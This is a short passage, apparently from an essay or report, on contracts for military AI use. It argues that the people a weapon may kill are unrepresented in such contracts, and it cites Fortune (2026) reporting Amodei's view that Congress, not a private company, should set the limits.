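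This still leaves out the people the weapon may kill, since neither party to the contract represents them. The law is supposed to protect their interests, which is a reason to take "any lawful use" seriously, but it has no specific rules for these weapons yet. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei acknowledged that a private company could not keep deciding such questions in the long term and that Congress should set the limits.
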